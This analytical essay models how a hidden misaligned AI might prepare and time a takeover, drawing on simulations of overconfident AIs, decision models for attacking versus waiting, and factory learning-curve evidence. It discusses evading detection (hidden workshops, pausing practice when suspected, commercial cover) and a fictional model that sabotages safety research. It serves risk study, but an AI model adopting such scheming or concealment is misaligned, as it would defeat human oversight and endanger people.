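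A hidden AI risks exposure with every test, and the longer it takes, the greater the risk that its developer replaces it first. Suppose each test has a 0.1% chance of exposing the AI. Testing in those four batches raises its chance of detection from about 37% to about 46%, but cuts the average time from almost 20 years to four weeks. Most AIs in a hurry would accept the added risk. The main limit is equipment, since an AI that suddenly needs 400 test rigs may attract more attention than one that uses the same rig for years.

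It is unclear how unreliable tests would change this choice. The 1999 working paper concluded that noisy or simplified tests make parallel testing more attractive, but the abstract published in 2001 says they make it less attractive. Either way, an AI with unreliable tests would need more of them. In the working paper's model, no finite number of imperfect tests makes a designer certain, so designers stop when they are confident enough. An AI that expected only one chance at a takeover might want to be very confident before it stopped testing.

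### When the most overconfident AI strikes first

The model so far has one AI, which knows how many trials it needs. If there are many AIs and each has to judge its own readiness, the one with the worst judgment may act too early and so warn people. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) explored this with simulations in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*. The title refers to a comic video in which one player of an online game charges at the monsters while his team is still planning, and gets everybody killed.

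In the main simulation, 1,000 AIs are secretly preparing to take over. Each would need ten years to reach its target, such as an 80% chance of victory. None of them knows this, so each estimates how long it needs and attacks once that time has passed. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years, so about two thirds fall between eight and twelve years. In one run, the first attack came after about three years. Over many runs, the most common time was 3.8 years, and the first attacker was always far short of the ten years it needed.

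Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. With 1,000 estimates, the lowest will usually be more than three standard deviations below the average, even if nearly all the others are sensible. The worst forecasters are also likely to be poor at carrying out an attack, so titotal expects the first attempts to fail and alarm people.

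An early failure is less likely when there are fewer AIs. With ten, the first attack most often came at 7.5 years, and the attacker was still almost never ready. With three, there was a decent chance that the first attack would come on time. titotal thought it equally likely to come at least four years early, but his own assumptions make that slightly less likely. They give a 12.5% chance that all three wait the full ten years and about a 7% chance that at least one attacks before year six.

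He also tried releasing the AIs one after another. In this version, developers release better models over five years. The preparation a model needs falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of its estimate of that time falls from three years to one. The median first attack came after only 1.7 years, before the good forecasters were released. It came from an early model that had underestimated the preparation it needed by more than seven years.

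The AIs won in one variant, where releases were spread over 50 years and the time needed fell from 100 years to one. The early models had such long plans that even the overconfident ones were still waiting when much better models overtook them. Cutting the initial requirement from 100 years to 70 made the first attack premature again. titotal concludes that AIs win if they improve quickly and their early errors are small. He considers this unlikely, and accepts that his argument would fail in a sufficiently sudden intelligence explosion. People who expect a fast takeover usually do so because they expect such an explosion, so the simulation alone will not persuade them.

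Learning by doing strengthens the argument in one respect. An AI that avoids practice for fear of being noticed has less evidence about its own readiness, so its estimate of that readiness is likely to be less accurate than that of an AI that has practised. Widely scattered estimates produce very early attacks.

### Whether AIs would make the same mistakes

The simulation treats the AIs' errors as independent, which is doubtful when thousands of AIs may be copies of a few models. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.9, the AIs share a large part of each error, and the part that differs between them has a standard deviation of only about 0.6 years. The lowest of 1,000 estimates is then about two years below the shared estimate instead of six and a half, and the expected first strike moves from year 3.5 to about year 8.

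| Number of AIs | Expected first strike, independent errors | With correlation 0.77 | With correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | year 3.5 | year 6.9 | year 8.0 |
| 10 | year 6.9 | year 8.5 | year 9.0 |
| 3 | year 8.3 | year 9.2 | year 9.5 |

These averages are a little earlier than the most common times because a few very early strikes lower them. Correlation also makes the first strike more dangerous. An AI that attacks in year eight of a ten-year plan may have most of what it needs, and in about one run in seven, the first of the 1,000 AIs would attack only after the full ten years.

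The middle column uses a measured correlation of 0.77. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and found this average correlation between their errors. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. The models were older, and the figure somewhat exaggerates how alike they think, because they all faced the same unpredictable events. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors whatever their reasons.

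Other comparisons suggest the same. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to almost every question they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong. If that continues, fewer models will be outliers that attack early as models improve.

It may not remove them all. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that most leading models made very similar forecasts on 113 questions, but that Grok 4 and a specially trained open model differed somewhat. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy, yet leaving it out harmed the best team of forecasters more than leaving out any other member. An unusual model's errors differ from everyone else's, which makes it useful in a team but also means it might be the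 first to attack. So the realistic number of independent judges is probably far below 1,000, though more than one.

Shared errors could also bring the first strike forward if the AIs are all too optimistic, and there is some evidence that they would be. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI agents estimated whether they had succeeded at tasks they had just finished. One based on Gemini put its chances at 77% on average, but it had succeeded 22% of the time. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work made their estimates better but still too high. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident. Some became less overconfident after failing at a few tasks, which suggests that trials can teach an AI whether it is ready as well as how to do the job.

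If the AIs in the simulation underestimated the time they needed by two years on average, the expected first strike at a correlation of 0.9 would move from year eight to year six. But overconfidence about a programming task is only indirect evidence about how an AI would judge a takeover, which it would presumably consider for much longer.

### Whether an AI can afford to wait

An AI that suspects it is overconfident could wait longer, but waiting is also risky. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a fixed reward in each period while it runs and has a 1% chance per period of being shut down by people. The AI values a reward in the next period at 99% of one now. If it cooperates indefinitely, its expected future is worth about 50 periods' reward. If it takes over immediately, it secures about 99 periods'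 reward, minus the cost of the takeover. Even a 1% risk of shutdown per period therefore makes the AI prefer to take over, unless the cost is more than about 49 periods' reward.

The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, the AI would need about a 51% chance of success to prefer an attempt to permanent cooperation, even if the attempt had no other downside. Assuming certain success also removes any benefit from preparing, so in the model, an AI that is going to attack has no reason to delay.

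The earlier example of an AI that must practise or gamble did include that benefit, and a simple rule covers all such cases. If s₁ is the AI's chance of success now, s₂ its chance after one more step of preparation, and h the risk of losing its opportunity during that step, it should continue preparing while (1 − h) × s₂ is greater than s₁. In the worked case, each trial carries a 2% risk of exposure, so it is worth running only if it raises the AI's chance of success by more than about a fiftieth of its current value, for instance from 10% to just over 10.2%. Early trials might easily do that, but late ones might not.

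The full programme of 200 trials is a poor choice for this AI, which has less than a 2% chance of completing it unnoticed. Even if completing it guaranteed victory, an AI that already had a 5% chance of winning would do better to attack at once than to attempt all 200 trials, though it might do better still by running some of them first. With the better disguise, it would have an 82% chance of completing the programme unnoticed, and would usually do better to delay its attack.

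Rivals add to the pressure to act early. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, imagines two AIs that could each gain a decisive strategic advantage with enough preparation. The longer one of them prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so each may attack at poor odds if it expects the odds to get worse. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. A failed takeover would warn people of the danger, but it might also kill millions. titotal adds that one attack could set off others, as the remaining AIs try to act before a crackdown.

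People can be the rivals too. Saklakov argues that if people know an AI would gain by attacking, they have reason to shut it down first, so there is no stable peace between the two. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that states worried about an AI-enabled first strike might also be quick to attack in a crisis, even if the worry is unfounded.

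The opposite view is that a weak AI would not attack at all. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI that is unsure of winning has less motive to fight, because its choice depends on the expected value of fighting compared with cooperating. An AI with a one in a hundred chance of winning might do much better by working for people and being rewarded for it.

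Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* develops this into a story about a fictional model, CoCo-Q, in 2028. CoCo-Q would like to seize power and expects a more capable successor to replace it soon. The simplest version of the argument implies that this should make it desperate, but it sees no plan promising enough to justify the risk of getting caught. It finds security flaws in its data centre without exploiting them and quietly sabotages some safety research. It never attempts a takeover, but its successor does and succeeds. In this story, people get no warning from the weaker system, even though it was misaligned and expected to be replaced soon.

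Redwood Research suggests that a developer could instead pay such an AI for evidence of its misalignment, or for help in making later systems safe, by donating to a foundation that pursues the AI's interests. The AI would have to trust people to keep the bargain, which may be difficult because it cannot sign a contract. But it might have few better options, since its successor may not share its goals.

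titotal replies to the idea of the cautious AI by asking whether every AI would be cautious. One that cared enough about an enormous prize might attack with a million-to-one chance, and the least cautious AI attacks first just as the most overconfident one does. This is a good reply if there are many AIs with different aims and temperaments. It is much weaker if there are a few models and thousands of copies, because a disposition to wait would be shared as widely as an error.

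Caution would also mean a long wait in his main simulation. For the first attack by any of 1,000 independent AIs to come in year ten on average, each AI would have to add about six and a half years to its own estimate. Half of them would then have to wait until after year 16, and if each had a 10% chance per year of being shut down or replaced, fewer than one in five would last that long.

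## What factory records show about the speed of learning

In the model of trials, every trial was equally useful. In factories, the first few units of a new product bring large improvements, and later units bring smaller and smaller ones. Engineers have measured this pattern for about ninety years, so factory records are good evidence of how quickly practice improves performance.

### Wright's law

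Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described the pattern in 1936. In its usual form, Wright's law is

cost = a × x⁻ᵇ

where x is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. The learning rate, meaning the percentage saved with each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. Wright found a rate of about 20% for aircraft, which corresponds to a b of 0.32.

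Suppose the first aeroplane of a new type takes 100,000 hours of labour. At a 20% learning rate, the second takes 80,000 hours, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. The hundredth takes about 23,000 and the thousandth about 11,000. The factory has to multiply its total output by 8.6 each time it halves the hours, so at a steady rate of production each halving takes 8.6 times as long as the one before.

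*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested forecasts based on the law against records of 51 products and technologies. The forecasts worked reasonably well, but a simpler rule, that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did about as well. The two rules are hard to tell apart because the output of most products grows by a fairly steady percentage. Each doubling of output then takes about the same number of years, so both rules predict about the same costs.

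An AI could learn faster by producing faster if production itself brings costs down, but this would help much less if costs fall because of progress elsewhere in the economy.

### A car plant's first year

One of the most detailed records comes from an American car plant, where Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed about 190,000 cars through a year of production. The manufacturer had just redesigned the car and reorganised the assembly line. Software logged the faults at several hundred operations on each car.

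Production began with about 70 defects per car. Eight weeks later the number had fallen to roughly 20, a drop of about 70% (more than 80% according to the paper's introduction), and by the end of the year it was around 10. Defects halved with each tenfold rise in cumulative output, or fell about 19% per doubling. This rate is very close to Wright's figure for aircraft, although it measures defects instead of cost.

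Learning was fast because production was fast. Cumulative output rose 100-fold in those eight weeks, for which the fitted curve predicts a 75% fall in defects. Levitt and colleagues found that the passage of time alone did not help. For a given number of cars built, defects rose slightly as the weeks went by. This weakens the second step of the argument, that trials take calendar time, because an AI with access to a large plant could make thousands of units in a week, though one with a small workshop might need decades to make as many.

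Seven weeks after the start, the plant added a second shift of new workers. They had prepared by watching the first shift for a week, yet their defect rate was lower than the first shift's from the outset and stayed 5–10% lower on average. Absences also made little difference to quality. Levitt and colleagues conclude that much of what the plant had learned was in its equipment and organisation rather than in its workers' heads. This may be partly because each team noted its problems on a whiteboard, and managers came round about every two weeks and fixed those they could at reasonable cost.

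An AI could pass on what it had learned even more easily than the plant did, because it is software. Once one copy had found a better way to fit a door, every other copy could use it the same day. But copying the software would not copy physical improvements, such as an adjusted tool or a moved workstation. An AI that took over a working plant would get those improvements too. One that set up a hidden plant elsewhere would have to reproduce them, which would be harder the more its machines and materials differed from the originals.

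New versions of the car caused setbacks. By the time the plant introduced a second model, 17 weeks into production, defects on the original had fallen by 85%. The second model started with fewer defects than the original had at first, but far more than the original had by then, and it took four weeks to catch up. A third model arrived 13 weeks later and still had about 16 defects per car at the end of the year, compared with about 8 for the other two. Its arrival also temporarily raised defects on the original by almost 30%, perhaps because it took up time that workers would otherwise have spent fixing problems there.

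All three models had similar frames and engines. If experience carried over only partly between models this similar, an AI could not count on ordinary factory work to prepare it fully for making an unfamiliar weapon. It might still recover quickly, as the plant did with the second model, if it could make the weapon in large numbers.

People at the plant knew where the problems were but could not fix them quickly. Early in the year, about 90% of defects came from a fifth of the workstations. Their share fell over the year, but those stations still produced a large part of the defects at the end. A more intelligent manager might have done better, but failing to notice problems was not the plant's main difficulty.

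### Whether practice causes the improvement

A falling cost curve does not prove that practice lowered costs. Jovanovic points out that much apparent learning comes from investments firms make when they introduce a product, such as training workers and assigning extra engineers.

The most famous dispute is about Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels that American yards built during the Second World War. Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles, took 273 days and 1.73 million hours of labour to build its first Liberty ship, but only 48 days and about 475,000 hours to build its last, delivered in 1944. Economists often treated this as unusually clean evidence of learning by doing, since the yards built the same ship repeatedly.

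*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) used archival records to show that the conditions had changed a great deal. Calship started building its first ships before its yard was finished. It kept adding cranes, welding equipment and workshops, and two thirds of its investment came after the initial plans. Equipment grew so closely in step with output that earlier researchers, who lacked good data on equipment, could easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. After Thompson allowed for the unfinished yard, the extra equipment and some smaller factors, only about 5% of the reduction in labour remained unexplained on average, and he concluded that there was "no room for learning by doing".

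This goes further than his method can support. Thompson attributed the entire gain over the first 20 ships to the unfinished yard, though the workers presumably learned something from building them. Some of the new equipment may also have been a response to problems on earlier ships. Thompson argues instead that the large investments followed unexpected government orders, and the dates fit. But the journal version, Thompson (2001), is more cautious. According to its abstract, estimates of learning are sensitive to the data on equipment, and the yards achieved part of the gain at the expense of quality.

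If equipment accounted for much of the improvement, an AI might need less practice than the learning curve suggests. But equipment also takes time to make and install, which would offset some of the time saved. A senior official in the shipbuilding programme told Congress that a new yard took about a year to get into full production. Equipment can also be hard to hide, as with cranes large enough to lift sections of a ship.

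The loss of quality matters for detection because visible failures can draw scrutiny. Ships that took less labour were more likely to crack, and the authorities had told the yards in early 1942 to put speed ahead of perfect workmanship. In January 1943 the *Schenectady*, a tanker 24 hours old, split almost in two while moored in calm water in Oregon. Ten Liberty ships had already suffered dangerous fractures, but the *Schenectady* was the first ship to break in full view of a city of half a million people. The newspapers reported it and the government set up a board of investigation. By April, engineers had made important changes to the design. Thompson estimates that these changes cut the risk of fracture for the most quickly built ships from a third to about a tenth.

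Ten serious failures had attracted little public attention before one led to an inquiry. The response was then fast and fairly effective, but it aimed to build better ships. If a hidden AI had been using the yards for practice, the investigators would have solved some of its engineering problems.

In a much larger study, *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) tried to separate the effect of practice from that of general progress. They point out that lower costs can also raise production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. The Second World War largely removed this problem, since military needs determined most orders. Wartime production also rose steeply and then fell, which broke the usual link between output and time. For example, Ford's output of its M-20 armoured car peaked in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the following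 spring. The labour needed for each car continued to fall, as one would expect if accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

The paper compares three sets of wartime records. In the labour data, experience alone gives the familiar 20% saving each time it doubles. Adding a time trend to account for progress that would have happened anyway reduces the estimated effect of experience.

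| Wartime records | Saving per doubling, after allowing for the time trend | Share of the decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Army contract prices | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the time trend contributed about equally. They could not tell how much of the experience effect came from practice itself, because research and investment tend to grow along with production. Products also varied widely.

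An AI could benefit from general progress without running any trials of its own. If it can wait, other people's work will make its task easier and give people no reason to suspect it. The same progress may also improve people's defences.

Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, studied how American aircraft plants improved. He found clear signs of reverse causation in the usual learning-curve estimates, so he used shifts in military strategy to isolate changes in demand. When demand rose by 1 percent, a plant's productivity rose by about a third of a percent on average, and by considerably more if the plant was already working near its limits. Plants switched from nearly handmade production to production lines, subcontracted work and took steps to reduce absenteeism. In 1944 alone, the industry made about twice the 50,000 planes President Roosevelt had called for, a target that had seemed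 almost impossible in 1940.

Ilzetzki's findings suggest that improvement depends on what people do with their experience. Levitt and colleagues similarly describe experience as an opportunity for managers to exploit. An AI that was better than a human manager at diagnosing faults and redesigning work should therefore learn more from each unit produced, even if it still had to produce those units.

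### How quickly factories forget

Some studies suggest that factories lose what they have learned when production stops. Levitt and colleagues estimate that the car plant lost 3% to 7% of its accumulated experience every week. Defects were about 6% higher on Mondays than on other days, which fits with some forgetting over the weekend, though the researchers suspect other causes too.

Even so, by their estimates, a plant that had reached 10 defects per car and then closed for 45 weeks would restart with 16 to 34, still far below the original 70. Shipyards may have lost even less of what they had learned. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier studies had, and says the true rate "may well be zero".

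This makes detection harder, because if someone became suspicious, an AI could stop practising for several months and resume not far from where it had left off. It could also spread its trials over a long period to attract less attention. Software that keeps complete records would presumably forget less than a factory, although its equipment could still deteriorate.

### What the curves leave out

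The greatest limitation of these curves is that they measure improvement in things that already work. In Wright's formula, x starts at one finished unit, so it leaves out the time it takes to make that unit. A week before full production, the car plant built a few dozen prototypes to find major problems and train its workers. Defect rates on these prototypes were extremely high and varied widely, and Levitt and colleagues left these cars out of the sample. Even the prototypes were versions of a kind of car that people had been making for decades.

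Funk and Magee, cited by Lafond and colleagues, found that technologies often improve a great deal before anyone produces them commercially. A learning curve therefore cannot confirm or refute estimates such as the 30 years in *Contra EY*, most of which concern new inventions and the industries that grew out of them. It is more useful for estimating how long an AI would take to turn one working device into thousands of reliable ones.

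One shift at the car plant could make more than 2,000 cars a week, and neighbours, suppliers and customers would also notice production on that scale. An AI might avoid this by making only a few units, since the early ones bring the largest gains. At a 20% learning rate, the tenth unit costs less than half as much as the first, and the hundredth less than a quarter. A hidden workshop might make ten units, but making 10,000 would usually require deliveries, electricity and staff that somebody would have to explain. Making a commercial product would be a good enough explanation.

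### Forecasts of an industrial explosion

Some forecasters use learning curves to estimate how fast AI could transform physical production. In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *The Industrial Explosion*, which its authors call a rough research note. It describes a process in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. This matters for takeover because an AI that could run its own industry would no longer depend on human workers. Forethought expects the process to start later than an intelligence explosion and go more slowly, in three stages.

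At first, AI directs human workers, who might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that it can watch and advise them. Forethought estimates that this could double individual workers' output, that better management could triple output, and that people moving from mental work to manual jobs could double it again, for a total increase of about tenfold. The estimate is based on gaps between average and top performers today. Some of those gaps may be due to better equipment, which advice cannot supply, and Thompson's shipyard findings are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

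Robots then replace the human workers. Forethought uses two methods to estimate that the stock of robots could at first double in about a year. The first starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half its physical capital. If it made only factories and machines, it could double in about two years, and better management by AI might shorten that to a year or less. The second method is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 worth of work a year would need about five months, but the time it takes to build new factories brings the estimate back to around a year. However, the appendix at one point gives the doubling time as "a few years".

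The forecast's largest assumption is that all output goes into further growth. One author acknowledged in a discussion of the forecast that the calculation implicitly assumes this. Only about 20% of output goes into investment today, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long. A reader said that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself faster than its panels generated as much energy as was used to make them, which takes one to four years with current technology. Another reply was that better technology could shorten this considerably.

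Growth speeds up as robots become cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Its figure for the whole economy is three doublings, equivalent to a learning rate of 21%, almost the same as Wright's. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one is shorter by a constant percentage, the effect is as follows:

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Learning rate | Time for a 1,000-fold increase in robots | The same, with 20% of output reinvested |
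|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 21% | 4.4 years | 22 years |
| 5 | 13% | 5.8 years | 29 years |

Uncertainty about investment therefore matters more than uncertainty about the learning rate. The forecast also depends on why costs fall, which is disputed. If practice accounts for only half of a typical fall, as the wartime data suggest, building more robots would speed up growth less than the learning curve implies. AI research might make up the difference by accelerating general progress.

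In the last stage, very small machines build other things, including copies of themselves. Forethought suggests that doublings could eventually take days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but they cannot rebuild an industrial economy. Forethought also warns that some other kind of equipment might improve more slowly than robots and limit the overall pace.

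If an AI needed this kind of growth before it could do without people, the growth would take years in most of these cases, and everyone would see the robot factories spreading. People might not see them as a threat, however, because the factories would be producing things they wanted, and governments might be competing to build them.

### Whether superintelligence would learn along a steeper curve

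A reader of the forecast objected that Wright's law describes how people learn, and that a superintelligence should need fewer doublings to halve a cost. One of its authors replied that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each unit, but that this would be a one-off gain. Costs would drop when the AI took over and then follow the same curve as before.

The disagreement is about whether intelligence acts like extra experience or changes b in Wright's formula. The difference is small at first but becomes very large. The table uses a 20% learning rate as the human baseline and shows how many units each kind of learner would need to make.

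| Target cost, compared with the first unit made by people | People | AI that learns ten times as much per unit | AI with twice the value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,300 | about 130 | about 36 |
| 1% | about 1.6 million | about 160,000 | about 1,300 |

The author asked why the AI's advantage should keep growing. The reader answered that it would if people reached a limit and the AI did not. For instance, ten-year-olds running a robot factory might never match professional engineers' costs, however many robots they made. Modern engineers can build a sound rope bridge on the first attempt, whereas an ancient society might have needed a thousand failures. The author agreed that people might stop improving earlier and that an AI could discover better ways of learning, as people discovered the scientific method.

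The rope bridge is a strong example because it concerns success on the first attempt, which ordinary learning curves do not cover. But modern engineers succeed because they have reliable theories and measured strengths for their materials, and much of that knowledge came from other people's trials. The example is evidence of a large advantage in well-understood fields, though it is less clear how much it shows about fields where nobody has taken the measurements.

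### Whether a shortage of data would slow AI down

Before AI can run an economy, it has to learn thousands of jobs, and today's systems need far more examples than people do. Sceptics therefore argue that collecting enough data on each job could take years or decades. In a 2026 reply, Forethought argues that this assumes AI will keep using today's learning methods. It expects AI to improve AI research inside data centres first, and to find methods for learning a job from about as little experience as a person needs.

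Such methods would come mostly from work on digital tasks, so they might not suit physical or social ones. Forethought argues that learning methods transfer well between fields even when trained systems do not. For example, a network trained only on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's training method works for both games. Similarly, the human brain evolved for life on the savanna, yet people now use it to do string theory.

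The human example is better evidence than AlphaZero. Chess and Go have exact rules and allow millions of free practice games, so AlphaZero's success at them is weak evidence about learning from a few expensive trials in a factory. People learn many kinds of skills from limited experience, though they often need years to become expert in one.

Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI would have more than 300 years of experience of that job to learn from. Skills specific to one position would take longer, because the AI would have to follow the only person who had them. Firms might also refuse to share information that gives them a competitive advantage. Forethought thinks that exclusive agreements could overcome this, and that once one firm in a competitive industry had adopted AI, the others would find it hard not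 to do the same. It guesses that AI would learn most work in such industries within a year of the software explosion.

Forethought concedes that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Data could also cause delays later, when AI systems invent techniques that no human has written about and surpass the experts whose work they learned from. Forethought would be surprised if these later problems more than doubled the length of the software explosion. One reader put more weight on the difficulty of gathering data within each field and fitting AI into existing organisations, and doubted that the explosion could begin before AI learned about as efficiently as people do.

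If Forethought is right, the first step of the argument becomes much weaker for existing jobs. AI could learn from people's past successes and failures, and the recording would happen openly, for an ordinary commercial purpose. An AI that had studied 300 years of car assembly might start where the second shift started and avoid most of the plant's early mistakes. But recordings only show how to do things that people already do, so an AI would have none to study for a machine that nobody had ever built.

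## What can be learned before the first attempt, and what cannot

Engineers who install the first machine of its kind have no recordings to learn from either. They can think, ask questions and run laboratory tests, but they may still run into problems in the factory that they didn't foresee. Von Hippel and Tyre traced what the engineers behind two new machines had missed, and asked whether the engineers could have known it in advance.

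### Two new machines in a factory

A large computer manufacturer had developed both machines for its own plants. The profiler used a laser to inspect tiny dots of solder paste on circuit boards. The placer, a robot arm with a camera, then set components on those dots. By the time of the study, the first profiler had been in use for 18 months and the first placer for two years. Users had reported 27 problems that were serious enough to repair and that the engineers had explained. Somebody had known about five of these before installation and left them for later, but nobody had expected the other 22.

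One surprise was that the placer's camera failed on light yellow boards. The camera had to pick out metal patterns on the surface of each board, and it did so reliably in the laboratory, where the samples from the factory happened to be green. Engineers discovered the problem when they came to the factory to investigate why the camera sometimes failed there. The factory staff knew that their boards varied in colour but had no idea that it mattered, and the designers never thought to ask.

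| Information that could have prevented the problem | Surprises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The designers already had it | 10 | Components slipped sideways on mounds of solder paste, which the laboratory had replaced with adhesive tape in its tests |
| It existed in the factory, but the designers lacked it | 5 | Some boards were yellow |
| It arose only after installation | 7 | Other engineers thinned the boards' plastic coating, and the profiler's laser began to reflect off metal inside the board |

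Better reasoning might have caught the ten problems in the top row. For example, the designers knew that the factory used solder paste, but they chose tape for the laboratory to avoid rules on hazardous materials, and they didn't foresee that a component's legs could skid off a mound of paste. Better questions might have caught the five problems in the middle row. No earlier study could have revealed the facts behind the last seven, because those facts did not exist yet. A more tolerant design, such as a profiler that worked with coatings of any likely thickness, might still have coped with a few of these problems.

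Even the 15 avoidable problems would have been hard to avoid. A circuit board has many properties, including size, weight, flexibility and chemical composition, and any of them might interfere with a machine. Colour became relevant only when the designers chose to use a camera, and yellow in particular mattered only because of the camera and lighting they chose. Each time they changed the design, a different set of facts mattered. An AI should have a large advantage at this kind of work, since it could recheck thousands of possible interactions after every change.

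The study covers only two machines from one company, and another pair could easily have produced a very different split. It also counts only the problems that got past the designers, so it cannot show what share of all faults designers catch in advance. It leaves out any faults that nobody had yet explained, which may have been the hardest to predict.

The seven late problems are still instructive because people caused them. Five came from users who had worked with the machines and wanted something different. Operators of the placer, for example, had to adjust positions much more often than anyone had expected. They used an obscure menu command to do it, then asked for a more convenient one. The other two problems came from engineers working on different parts of the production process. Von Hippel and Tyre contrast these problems with those of building the first supersonic aircraft, whose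 builders did not know all the stresses it would face but could be sure that nature would not change during the project.

A takeover plan would depend on people as well as on nature. An AI could measure the strength of a steel part once and rely on the answer, but what it had learned about a government or a company would be less reliable, because people would change their behaviour once the plan began, and some would try to stop it. Surprises like the last seven would therefore probably be a larger share of the total in a takeover than they were for these machines.

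Most of the mismatches that had existed from the start were found within a month of installation. Finding them took little time, but factory staff were the first to notice all 22 surprises. If an AI introduced a new machine in this way, people would see its failures, though they would probably just ask it to fix the machine.

Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, re-examined the same 27 problems and found that the engineers had understood only two without seeing the evidence for themselves. In one case, users complained by phone that the placer was gradually drifting out of position. The engineer thought they must be programming it wrongly, but they insisted they weren't. When he visited the plant, he saw at once that two screws on the camera head had come loose. The users could easily have checked the screws if he had thought to ask.

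Engineers travelled between the laboratory and the plant 61 times over the 27 problems, driving two to three hours each time. On 87% of these visits they mainly observed or experimented, and on the rest they worked the problem out by discussing it with other people. An AI with cameras in the plant would avoid the driving, and a good diagnostician might have asked about loose screws on the first call. But an AI that could work only by sending messages to contractors would be in the same position as the engineer on the phone.

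### Where laboratory work can replace factory experience

In the drug-manufacturing projects Pisano studied, laboratory work seemed to speed up development only in traditional chemistry. His explanation is that chemists understood their processes well enough to use laboratory experiments to predict much of what would happen in the factory. Developers who worked with living cells had to learn more of this in the factory.

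The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. With only 23 projects split between two fields, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit in biotechnology. Firms also chose how much laboratory work to do, and may have done more on projects they expected to be difficult. Pisano measured development time, so his results would not show any other benefits of laboratory work, such as a purer product.

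Advances in biology since 1994 have probably moved some of the learning from the factory to the laboratory or the computer. AlphaFold can help a researcher choose a protein to make, but it is much less help with making the protein in bulk, which depends on how living cells feed, grow and respond to conditions in a large tank. Improvements in bulk production probably come more from experience. Manufacturers have now made many antibody drugs with similar cells and equipment, so laboratory results for the next one are a better guide than they used to be. That experience would help less with a product unlike any before it.

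An AI that needed only familiar chemistry could make most of its mistakes in a small laboratory, where few people would see them, whereas one that needed unfamiliar biology would have to work at full scale sooner, with larger equipment and more staff.

Deep theory does not remove the need for practice on site, though. Physicists understand semiconductors very well, but according to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, some of what engineers learn while developing a new process applies only to the plant where they developed it, and is lost when the company moves the process to another plant. An AI that perfected a process in secret and then seized a factory to run it could expect a similar setback, at the point when a setback would do the most harm to its plan.

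### The Mars Observer

Some projects allow no repairs after the start, so their success depends almost entirely on what engineers learned beforehand. Yudkowsky argues in his May 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that artificial superintelligence (ASI) is such a project. One of his main examples is the Mars Observer, a probe that cost $813 million.

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve, collected in the pipes during the flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics and chemistry, had experience from earlier probes, and could test equipment in vacuum chambers. But on Earth they could not reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

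The failure resembles that of the slipping components because the designers had the science they needed and might have worked out what the vapours would do. But the placer's designers could watch it fail in a factory and then repair it.

Yudkowsky uses the loss of the Mars Observer probe to illustrate his worry about the first critical try. In a comment on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project pointed out that being a first try is a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit meets conditions that no earlier rocket has met, while the eleventh flight of an identical capsule to the same space station may differ from earlier flights only in who is aboard. Other readers thought that their real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how much people can learn from weaker AI systems, and that the essay did little to settle it. They seem right, since one loss shows that careful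 preparation can fail but not how often it does.

The argument about a single try also applies to an AI's plan. An AI might have rehearsed parts of a takeover in simulations or ordinary work, but nobody would have been fighting back during the rehearsals.

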